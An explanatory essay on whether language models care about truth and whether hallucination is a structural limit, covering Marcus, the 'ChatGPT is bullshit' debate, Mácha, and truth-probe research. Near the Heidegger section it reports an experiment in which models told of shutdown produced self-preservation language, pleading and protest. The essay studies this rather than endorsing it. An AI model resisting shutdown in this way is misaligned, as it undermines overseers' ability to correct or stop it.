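# Do AI systems have any regard for truth and coherence, and is hallucination a structural limit of current designs?

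## The claim, and how a language model comes to state something false

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. After training on enormous collections of writing, the models can answer questions, summarise documents and write software. They also state falsehoods, usually in the same tone as everything else. In February 2023 Google published a demonstration in which its chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken such pictures in 2004, as Clubic's *Hallucinations de l'IA* notes. Researchers call an output like Bard's a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

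The problem has outlasted several generations of models. Developers now often supply a model with relevant documents before it answers, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that this has made answers more accurate but not fully reliable. Critics conclude from the problem's persistence that language models have no regard for truth or coherence, and that the falsehoods come from the design itself, so only a new paradigm, with something other than a trained next-token predictor at its core, could eliminate them. Here, a system has regard for truth in a functional sense, which need not involve feeling, if it registers whether a statement is likely true and this affects what it says. Coherence is logical agreement among its own answers.

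### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The best-known proponent of both conclusions is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. "These systems have no conception of truth," he said on a New York Times podcast in January 2023, in a passage that Mind Matters' *AI* reprints. He added that they were "fundamentally bullshitting". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word in a similar sense, to mean talking without caring whether what one says is true.

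Marcus wrote in *Humans versus Machines* that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood", have no reasoning process reliable enough to guarantee their inferences, and cannot check their own work. They produce true and false sentences by the same process, a statistical reconstruction of which words are likely in a given context. Because that process also lets a model generalise beyond the sentences in its training data, he expects some errors even when the data is perfect.

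Marcus's standard illustration is an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. It called Shearer British, though he is an American from Los Angeles, and it got the name of his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* wrong. In his May 2025 essay *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus compared the process to filling in a form with slots for a nationality, a profession and a claim to fame. On this account, many entertainers in the training text are British, so words for entertainers often appear near the word "British", and the model puts that word in the nationality slot. Marcus inferred this mechanism from the output, without looking inside the network. The example still carries some weight because Shearer's birthplace is on Wikipedia and in many other places, so a shortage of text about him is a poor explanation of the error.

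The part of the charge about coherence rests on what Marcus calls a world model, a stable, updatable internal record of the things in some part of the world. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus described asking ChatGPT whether a queen in chess can jump over a knight. It correctly said no and explained why, but in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT tried that move. Marcus takes this as a sign that nothing inside the system connects the rule it can state to the board it is playing on. His examples come from models of 2025 or earlier, and as anecdotes they show that an error can happen but not how often.

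On the second conclusion, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that larger models and more data had left hallucination unsolved and that a trustworthy system would probably need "genuinely new ideas". He proposes combining neural networks with explicit rules and databases. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, the physicist Brian Greene asked him whether steady improvement might make errors so rare that nobody needs to worry about them. Marcus answered that progress can level off before errors reach zero, and that he thought it was doing so. In November 2026 he softened a little in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), allowing that there is an argument that things are improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the money invested.

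Others hold one or both parts of this position. DeLong (2026), in *Please*, called the models "compressed correlation engines, not minds" after a chatbot described a fantasy novel that does not exist. In Bronsdon's (2026) interview *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*, Dan Klein, chief technology officer of the AI company Scaled Cognition, argues for the claim in the title. Erik Larson, a writer cited by Mind Matters, thinks that only new methods will reduce hallucination. Two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, are building systems around world models, according to Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025). A person can pursue a different design without believing that present models are indifferent to truth.

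Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that hallucination does not show a lack of understanding. Diario UNO's *Por qué la inteligencia artificial "alucina" datos* reports his argument that human memory also rebuilds events from fragments and fills the gaps with what seems likely, yet nobody concludes that people understand nothing. Marcus replies that similar errors can have different causes, and that human failings do not fix a machine's. Both points seem right. Hinton's comparison is a reason not to infer indifference to truth from false statements alone, but it is not evidence that models have a regard for truth.

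The main opposition to the second conclusion comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucinations are ordinary statistical errors, which persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If so, changing the rewards would do much to reduce hallucination. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also disagrees with Marcus, but on a broader point. As summarised in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he thinks new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. He was speaking of progress in general, so it does not follow that scale would fix hallucination in particular. Amodei and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the debate.

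### Why the two conclusions need separate evidence

Marcus presents the second conclusion as a consequence of the first, but the two are independent. A printed almanac has no regard for truth, since its pages would stay the same if the tides changed, yet it can be almost free of error. A conscientious historian who cares whether each sentence is right and marks her doubts can still get things wrong because the records she needed were destroyed.

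A falling error rate does not refute the charge that AI systems are indifferent to truth, because a system can give more correct answers without having any regard for truth. Finding an internal signal of truth in a model would not show that the present design can ever become reliable, since the signal might be too weak or might fail where facts are scarce. A proof that every possible computer program must sometimes err would not support the case for a new paradigm, because the replacement would also be a computer program.

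### From a question to a false date

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and this step is called sampling. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation starts again. For a question *q*, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

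P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large collection of text. A training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose writers continue a phrase with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. The average penalty is then lowest when the model assigns those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula doesn't measure truth, but truth still affects training indirectly, because much of what people write is true and a network that has absorbed facts predicts their writing better than one that has not.

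Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Human raters or automatic checks score the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

Suppose a user asks a language model on what day of the year Tomas Wrede was born. Wrede is an invented town archivist whose name appears once in the training text, in a newspaper item that does not give his birthday. The probabilities in this example are invented too. The model has seen thousands of biographies, so it gives a high probability to an answer that opens "Tomas Wrede was born on". A date should come next, but the probability is spread across the year, with each month getting about one in twelve and each day within a month about one in thirty. If "September" has a probability of 0.09, and "10" has a probability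 of 0.034 once "September" is in place, the whole date has a probability of about 0.003. The model still has to choose a date, so it draws one at random according to these probabilities. In this case it draws September 10 and tells the user that Wrede was born on that day.

If Wrede's real birthday is equally likely to be any day of the year, that sentence has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Choosing the most probable date instead of drawing at random would not help, because the model's slight preference for one date over another carries no information about Wrede. When the question is about Albert Einstein, the model puts nearly all the probability on March 14, but the answer has the same grammatical form and tone. The first distribution is flat and the second has a single sharp peak, but sampling outputs only one date from each, so the answer doesn't show which kind of distribution it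 came from.

A model that abstained would have answered "I don't know". Post-training might have taught it to put most of its probability on those words whenever that probability would otherwise be spread over many dates. Alternatively, separate software might read the probabilities and withhold any answer below a threshold. A threshold of 50%, for example, would block the date for Wrede but allow Einstein's. Either method would also withhold some correct answers, since a date that the model holds with 40% confidence would be correct four times in ten.

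The threshold also works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. The model in the example is well calibrated about Wrede, since it gives each date a tiny probability and each date has a tiny chance of being right, but it still states one as fact. Strictly, a token's probability also describes how a text is likely to continue rather than how likely a claim is to be true, and a popular myth can be a very likely continuation.

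OpenAI used the same kind of example, with the same date, when it announced the work of Kalai and colleagues. Abbott quotes the passage in *Why language models hallucinate*, which disputes OpenAI's account. On a thousand questions like the one about Wrede, a model that guesses gets about three right and states about 997 falsehoods, while one that abstains gets none right and states no falsehoods. The guessing model scores higher on a test that counts only correct answers.

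### What counts as a hallucination

In a fabrication, such as Wrede's birthday, the model invents a fact about the world. Invented court rulings, invented academic references and Shearer's British nationality are also fabrications. Unfaithfulness is a different failure, in which the model contradicts or adds to a document it was given. Clubic points out that an unfaithful statement can be true. If a summary of a contract mentions a deadline that the contract omits, the summary is unfaithful even if the parties did agree on that deadline by telephone.

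The difference matters for remedies because giving a model the right document can supply a missing fact but does not guarantee that the model will stick to the document. Marcus cites a test from early 2025 that gave models the CNN articles containing the answers to sixty questions. Their hallucination rates still ranged from 15% to 60%.

To lie is to say something one believes is false in order to deceive. The Wrede example does not fit this definition, because the model had no other date to conceal. Marcus himself insists that language models do not lie, because they have no intentions. Whether a model ever states something it internally registers as false is a separate question, which the mechanics of sampling do not settle.

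Reasoning mistakes are harder to separate from hallucination. Marcus mentions that Claude once calculated 8.8 − 8.11 as −0.31, when the answer is 0.69. The question contained everything needed, so the error was in a step of the calculation. The result is still a falsehood stated as fact, and in a long answer a reader often cannot tell whether the model miscalculated a number or made it up.

### Four meanings of "structural"

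People who call hallucination a structural limitation usually mean that it will persist however much developers enlarge or tune the current design. The word covers at least four causes, and each would have produced the false date differently.

One possible cause of false statements is a limit on any computable or finite system. No finite memory can hold every birthday, and no program can answer every question correctly. This limit applies to transformers (the neural network design behind almost all current language models), hand-built databases and any future system. It does not obviously force a system to make something up, since a database with no entry for Wrede returns "no record".

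Another source of error is learning from text. Wrede's birthday may have appeared only once among billions of training sentences, or not at all. Any system limited to the same text would lack the same information, whatever its internal design. The remedy would be better data or a way to look things up.

The fault may instead lie in the transformer, or in generating an answer one token at a time. Once the model has produced "Tomas Wrede was born on", the sentence calls for a date, and a system that chose its answer before writing might have avoided giving a false one. A transformer may also be unable to carry out certain chains of steps reliably, even when it has all the relevant facts.

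Finally, the cause may be how developers grade and tune their models. If answering "September 10" earns more points on average than "I don't know", training will favour "September 10". Changing the scoring could then remove many hallucinations without changing the network's design.

The case for a new paradigm depends largely on which of these causes is at work. A fault in the transformer or in token-by-token generation would support it directly. A limit on all computable systems would undercut it, and bad grading would make it unnecessary. Ignorance inherited from text falls in between, because a search tool might be enough to fix it. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame statistics and grading. Marcus's objection predates the transformer and applies to other neural networks too. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that in 1998 he trained small neural networks to reproduce whatever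 number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could reproduce some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones, which end in 1, because every training example ended in 0. He concluded that such networks interpolate between the examples they have seen and do not learn the rule behind them. If that still holds for networks many millions of times larger, replacing the transformer with another neural network trained in the same way would not answer his objection.

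## Are language models indifferent to truth?

Marcus said on a podcast that language models were "fundamentally bullshitting". In June 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, made a full argument for this claim in their article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They took their concept of bullshit from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Several philosophers have since replied to them.

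### The liar and the bullshitter

A liar needs a view about what is true, because she wants her listener to believe something else, but Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't need one. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter only has to try to deceive people about "his enterprise". He appears to be telling them how things are, and what he says may even be true, but he is really trying to impress them or sell them something.

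Fisher (2024) illustrates bullshit with a politician who visits a town and says that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he does not mind whether his listeners agree, as long as they think he is sincere. Fisher lists four conditions from a common summary of Frankfurt's account. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether her statement is true and to what her audience believes, she intends to hide that she is bullshitting, and she cannot be lying at the same time. Critics have offered counterexamples to all four conditions, and some doubt that any single definition fits every case. Until chatbots arrived, though, everyone in the debate assumed that a bullshitter has a mind.

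### From design to indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater count an utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires that the speaker intend to mislead the audience about what they are up to, as the politician does, while "soft" bullshit requires only indifference. They think some of Frankfurt's examples count only as soft bullshit. For instance, the advertisers who suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys hardly pretended to believe it.

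Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has five premises:

1. ChatGPT's designers built it to produce text that passes for human writing, which it does by finding likely continuations. They did not build it to convey truths.
2. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they match its design, so it intends to be convincing, whether or not it is accurate.
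5. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.

It follows that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. One objection is that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet we don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions. They concede that likely sentences are often true, since people are right more often than chance. But a good human bullshitter also says many true things, so they don't think accuracy above chance shows any concern for truth.

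Hicks and colleagues are less sure about hard bullshit, for which ChatGPT would need something like an intention to deceive. They suggest that it might get one from its function. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards humanlike text, much as a breeder selects dogs for a trait, and some philosophers hold that such selection can give a thing a purpose. If ChatGPT's purpose is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner with aims of its own, and it has no such aims, then it misleads people about what it is doing. They admit that this argument depends on contested views of the mind.

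Premise 5 is the weak point because it infers what affects a system's output from what the system intends. A mercury thermometer intends nothing, yet its reading depends on the temperature. If being indifferent to truth means saying the same thing whether or not it is true, then a system can lack intentions without being indifferent. Hicks and colleagues would also have to show that a program built to find likely text cannot be sensitive to truth.

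### What training to predict text leaves open

What a process selects for does not determine how the selected thing works. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, whether or not they perceive the world accurately. It still produced hawks that can see where a mouse is, because hawks that got this wrong caught fewer mice. Hicks and colleagues compare training to artificial selection when they argue that language models produce hard bullshit. That comparison weakens their case that the models are indifferent to truth, because selection for likely text might also produce machinery that tracks facts.

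Whether training to predict text favours correct answers depends on whether they help prediction. Suppose the training text contains thousands of sums but not "347 + 585 =". A network that has only memorised sums has to guess the answer. A network that has learned to add will put most of its probability on 932 and receive a smaller penalty when that sum appears in new text. In this case, the aim of predicting text favours the network that can add.

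Common myths are a harder case. Suppose that 80% of the sentences on how much of the brain people use repeat the myth that it is a tenth, and the other 20% correct it. (The percentages are invented.) If nothing else in the text helps the model tell which is coming, the best it can do is match those shares, for an average penalty of:

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

Now suppose that the corrections all come from medical textbooks and the myth comes from everywhere else. A network that recognises textbook style can bring the penalty close to zero, but it has to store both the myth and the correction and keep them apart. The trained network then distinguishes the two claims, but which one it outputs depends on the surrounding text. It may also have learned only what textbooks tend to say, which is a good guide to truth but not the same as truth.

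The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar case in general terms. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint by the philosopher Mácha that has not been peer reviewed, quotes his reply to the objection that models have learned only to predict the next word. Chalmers points out that later training usually rewards true answers, and that predicting the next word as well as possible may require largely true beliefs about the world. Mácha answers that "as well as possible" can mean most probable or most truthful, and that these differ when a falsehood is more common in print than its correction. He gives as examples the brain myth and older text that calls Pluto the ninth planet. His answer shows that the aim of training sometimes pushes a model towards saying something false, but not that the model has failed to distinguish it from the truth.

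In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, compares a language model to a compass. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, he argues, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. He concludes that calling the model indifferent to truth is misleading, though he accepts that it lacks understanding.

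The compass comparison is a good one, and it also suggests where models should fail to track the truth. A compass becomes unreliable near the magnetic poles, and a model should become unreliable where text is scarce or mostly wrong. But a compass needle moves when the field changes, while a trained model doesn't respond to changes in the world until someone retrains it or gives it new text. In the Shakespeare example, the output depends on the truth mostly because people who knew the play's title wrote it down, and a printed almanac depends on the truth in the same way. Routledge's example therefore shows that a model's output can carry information about the world, but it doesn't by itself show that the model registers which of two statements is true.

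Routledge also questions how Hicks and colleagues decide what ChatGPT is for. A longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025), distinguishes several philosophical accounts of function, drawing partly on Larry Wright (1973). On Wright's account, roughly, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. People pay for chatbots partly because the answers are often right, and developers adjust their models to keep those customers. If that is part of why ChatGPT exists in its present form, then giving accurate answers is one of its functions, along with sounding human. This would undermine premise 1, although a thing can perform its function badly.

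### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Some critics think the charge is a category mistake. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, argues that Frankfurt was describing speakers who hold beliefs and have an attitude towards truth. On this view, calling a language model indifferent makes no more sense than calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Gunkel and Coghlan also objected in 2025, in the journal that published the original article, that Frankfurt's notion misdescribes these systems. Routledge thinks that neither their reply nor Fisher's fully addresses Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms.

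Fisher argues that if language models have no intentions, they may not be speakers at all, in which case they cannot be bullshitters either. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true, and on the standard view, saying something requires the right intentions. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. Hicks and colleagues can say that a mindless thing is automatically indifferent, because indifference is just the absence of an attitude, but that would not make it a speaker.

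Routledge's version of the objection is that bullshit needs an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a script is likewise indifferent to whether his lines are true, but he is not bullshitting, because he has no such motive. That seems right as a reading of Frankfurt's moral complaint, and it counts against the charge of hard bullshit. But Hicks and colleagues devised the category of soft bullshit to cover cases without a motive, so on that point the dispute is largely about how broadly to use the word "bullshit".

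The question of indifference remains even if everyone stops using the word "bullshit". A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent whether or not the kitchen is on fire, and we can test for that fault without deciding whether the alarm is an agent. In this functional sense, a language model can be indifferent to truth without having a mind, though it may turn out not to be indifferent. The objection from agency removes the moral criticism of the model but leaves the factual question open.

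### Fisher's guardrails

Fisher accepts this and offers a definition that applies to machines. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without assessing whether its answer is true or false. She argues that models do this by default, because predicting the next word involves no such assessment, but that they can avoid it with suitable guardrails.

Fisher's own test shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a system checks its answers. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, from which Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it replied that there was no record of such an incident. It looked as if the system had begun checking its answers,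 but Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories from the same or similar prompts. The two replies could also be different random draws from the same probabilities.

Real guardrails could act before or after the model writes its answer. Software could hold the answer back, compare it with online sources, and remove or flag whatever does not match. Or the system could recognise a factual question and pass it to another program, such as Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from stored data. If a user asks for the distance between two cities, ChatGPT rewrites the question, Wolfram|Alpha calculates the distance from the cities' coordinates, and ChatGPT puts the result into a sentence. Fisher thinks that whenever this happens, ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting.

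Hicks and colleagues disagree because the model writes its query to the other program the same way it writes everything else, by estimating what a suitable query looks like, and then treats the reply as more text to build on. They cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 often failed to put a problem in a form that Wolfram|Alpha could use. That evidence is old and covers only one system, and a badly written query does not show indifference, since a careful person can also misuse a reference book. The two sides differ on whether regard for truth has to belong to the language model or can belong to the whole system around it. Anyone asking whether language models themselves are indifferent to truth has to choose between these views, although a user who just wants the distance between two cities does not.

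Fisher's standard is also low, so a model could stop bullshitting and still be inaccurate. She requires only that the process take some account of truth or falsity. The checked answer can still be false and the sources poor. Similarly, a person who sincerely repeats what he read in a bad newspaper is mistaken without being a bullshitter.

Fisher's argument has a further gap. She writes that, "as far as we know", next-word prediction does not assess the truth of what it produces. Next-word prediction has no separate checking step, but the example of the sums suggests that something like checking could happen inside the network. Experiments on the network's internal states are needed to find out whether it does.

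### Mácha's claim that models have no propositions

Mácha's own charge is more fundamental than Frankfurt's and concerns propositions. A proposition is what a sentence states, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Mácha starts from a remark that the psychologist Steven Pinker made to Richard Dawkins in June 2025. Pinker said that nothing in a neural network corresponds to a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that the network's output blends things that tend to occur together.

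*Language Without Propositions* separates two problems. The "truth source problem" is that training text, users' prompts and search results all mix truth with falsehood without reliably labelling which is which. The "truth representation problem" is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while only whole propositions can be true or false. Mácha regards the representation problem as the main cause of hallucination and argues that it would persist even if every sentence in the training text were true. He therefore thinks a language model, which has no concept of truth to ignore, is worse placed than a bullshitter, who knows what it would be to speak truthfully and could do so if he wished.

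Part of his evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts inside a trained model. In a 2021 study by De Cao and colleagues, a model named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. Mácha reports that changing the answer to Windhoek also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If each fact had its own place in the network, correcting one should not affect the others.

That result shows that facts overlap in storage, but a fact can be represented without being stored separately. Changing one stored number in a compressed photograph can alter a whole block of the picture, yet the file still represents the face in it. Mácha grants that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers a network computes with), and he acknowledges studies that found patterns in a network's activity associated with whether a statement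 is factual. These concessions narrow the claim to saying that models lack a *separate* representation for each proposition. This might well make their knowledge hard to update, and it might produce some false statements, but it doesn't show that truth cannot influence what they say.

Mácha adds that the network's middle layers, where Chalmers hopes to find propositions, take shape during post-training. This is mistaken. Pretraining adjusts all the layers together, so a representation of facts in the middle layers need not have been added during post-training.

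Mácha also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker as having beliefs only if most of what the speaker says is true and consistent. Mácha thinks language models hallucinate too much to qualify. Chalmers replies that people give many wrong answers too, and that on many subjects the models are consistently right. Because Davidson's condition is about most of what a speaker says, a model can make many errors and still meet it. Whether a model does depends on how often it errs in ordinary use, which can't be determined from its architecture alone.

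The clearest evidence against Mácha would be an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones across subjects and phrasings, including statements the model has never seen, and that changes the model's answers when researchers alter it. His position would be stronger if every candidate signal turned out to track something simpler, such as how familiar a sentence sounds, and no longer separated true from false when researchers added the word "not" to the statements.

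### A Heideggerian argument about transformers

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Martin Heidegger's account of what it is to have a world. For Heidegger, people encounter things as already meaningful, within a web of tasks and purposes, rather than first perceiving isolated objects and then attaching meanings to them. They encounter a hammer, for example, as something for building. Time, mood and care, his term for a concern with how things turn out, hold this web together.

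A transformer builds a web of relations, but only among words. Its central mechanism, self-attention, updates the representation of each token by weighing its relation to others in the text. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that this explains both the models' fluency and their hallucinations. They call the web "flat" because nothing in it corresponds to time or practical use. They imagine asking a model how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. Because both names occur near words about astronomy and philosophy, the model may write a fluent account of this impossible influence. The same model often gives the right dates if asked directly when the two men lived.

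They concede that the most advanced models are less likely to make this particular mistake, and they credit "scaffolding", by which they mean aids such as retrieval and reinforcement learning that hide the flatness without removing it. That description fits retrieval, which supplies text from outside, but not reinforcement learning, which changes the network's own weights. If that training leads a model to reject impossible chronologies, it has changed how the transformer handles time rather than hidden its real behaviour.

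Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that a transformer cannot abstain, because it must always produce another token. But it can produce the tokens for "I don't know", so having to continue the text does not force it to answer the question.

Their examples are seven short prompts given to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Two of the answers are hallucinations. One is a fabrication, in which Marie Curie discovers nuclear fission in 1950. The other is unfaithful to its prompt, because it places a flashlight on the shelf with the batteries when the prompt had put it in the drawer. The other five prompts are unfinished sentences of the kind that open a story. In one of them, John meets Sarah at a train station and gives her "the assignment she had requested via email". This is fiction, so it is not a false statement about anything. The examples also don't show how often such failures occur, since there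 is only one output for each prompt.

In the paper's larger experiment, Ackermann and Emanuilov told each of twelve models that it was about to be shut down. This statement appeared alone, after a fictional history of the model's reasoning, or after a reminder that the model had no self or goals, with ten trials per condition. The fictional history increased self-preservation language in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder reduced it in most. Ackermann and Emanuilov take this as a sign that models recombine human talk about survival to stay coherent. They may be right, but the experiment measured pleading and protest, not false statements about the world. It also tested only transformers, so it cannot show that the transformer design is responsible. They call the study illustrative and note that the developers' later training may have affected the results.

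If they are right, hallucinations should cluster where an answer depends on time, mood, practical use or a particular historical setting. A fair test would compare error rates on questions about the order of events with those on questions about other facts that appear equally rarely in the training text. If the rates matched, rarity would explain the failures without any appeal to Heidegger. A second test would train a different kind of network on the same text. If it made the same mistakes, the fault would lie with learning from words alone, as the complaint that tokens refer only to tokens already suggests.

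### A functional test

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* asks what truth-seeking would look like in something that is not an agent. One answer is a three-part test, and a system may pass each part on some subjects and fail it on others.

**The system registers which statements are likely to be true.** A system passes this test if something inside it separates true statements from false ones, even when the false ones sound more familiar. For example, Sydney is more famous than Canberra, so a system that registered only which words go together might favour the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia over the true claim that Canberra is.

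**What a system registers as true affects what it asserts.** A model fails this test if it gives the right dates for Aristotle and Galileo but still describes their lessons together, because it has the information and does not use it. A human bullshitter could also fail, by knowing the truth and ignoring it. To pass, a system must be more likely to assert a statement because it registers the statement as true. A liar fails because she avoids saying what she takes to be true, even though her statements depend closely on it. Fisher imagines a model that would also fail, because it would release only statements it had judged false. The Bullshit Index is one proposed measure of the link between what a model registers as true and what it asserts.

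**It revises its answer when shown evidence.** If a model says that Canberra is the capital, it should keep that answer when a user contradicts it without support, but change it when the user shows it a new law moving the capital elsewhere. A system that changes its answer in both cases is following the latest text it has read, and one that keeps it in both is no more responsive to evidence than the almanac. In the test that Marcus cites, the models that answered wrongly despite having the relevant CNN articles failed this requirement on those questions.

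A system could pass all three parts of the test without caring about anything. Hicks and colleagues could therefore accept that a system had passed and still deny that it has any concern for truth, since they hold that ChatGPT tracks truth only "indirectly, and incidentally". *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also distinguishes simulating a concern for truth from having one. Ackermann and Emanuilov would object that nothing can mean anything to a system that doesn't care, so it has no statements of its own to test. Mácha might accept the form of the test but insist that the system register propositions, not just something that usually accompanies true ones.

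The test also leaves out intention and responsibility. A system can pass without meaning to inform anyone, and nobody can hold it responsible for its wrong answers. In 2023 a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to prepare a brief, and the judge fined the lawyers involved after most of the cases cited in the brief turned out not to exist.

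## Do models register internally what is true and what they do not know?

To study whether anything inside a model separates true statements from false ones, researchers with a copy of the model can inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The answers alone cannot settle the question. Most of these experiments use fairly small models that anyone can download.

### How a probe works

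A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers feed a model hundreds of short statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and record the activations at the end of each one. They then fit a classifier, a formula that guesses "true" or "false" from the activations alone. Finally, they test the classifier on statements about other subjects.

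The arithmetic can be very simple. Suppose a layer computed only two numbers per token, and that the activations averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. (These values are invented.) The probe takes the direction from the false average to the true one:

θ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

A new statement produces the activations (2.6, 1.2). The midpoint between the two averages is (2, 1.5), so the statement lies (0.6, −0.3) away from it, and its score is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.5. A positive score means "true". A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.5), turns the score into a probability of about 0.82.

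Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes of this kind on LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means in English. In the versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations, which they could not have done if they had only learned which numbers go together.

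The probes might still have been detecting likely text rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, where the likely wording is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Among their negated statements about translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was −0.89. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some of the negated datasets, so the larger models must hold some information about truth beyond how likely a sentence is.

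### What a probe may have found instead

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe that is accurate on plain statements can fail on negated ones. They rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. On scientific facts, a subject left out of the probe's training data, it was right 81% to 83% of the time. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. They then trained new probes on the plain versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%.

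They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and looks for a probe *p* that gives them probabilities adding up to one, with one of the two close to zero. Training minimises this penalty:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

A probe can reach a penalty of zero by labeling every plain sentence true and every negated one false. In two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann examined, the probes came close to this, giving plain sentences an average score of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, though only about half of each were true. Accuracy across their experiments ranged from 50% to 57%. The procedure included a step meant to hide which sentences were negated, but it didn't work.

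Marks and Tegmark partly addressed the problem with negation by training probes on statements about cities together with their negations. These probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Model size also mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both, as one would expect if the larger model represented truth more generally.

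Levinstein and Herrmann raised another objection that more training data does not remove. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also widely believed, easy to check online and present in textbooks. A probe that detected common belief instead of truth would score just as well, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their experiments cannot tell these properties apart. The difference matters most when a common belief is wrong. For example, a detector of common belief would mark as false the correction to the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

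### Changing the signal to see whether the answer changes

Even a probe that does track truth may be picking up information the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can predict prices well by reversing his advice, but he does not believe her predictions and will keep investing according to his own.

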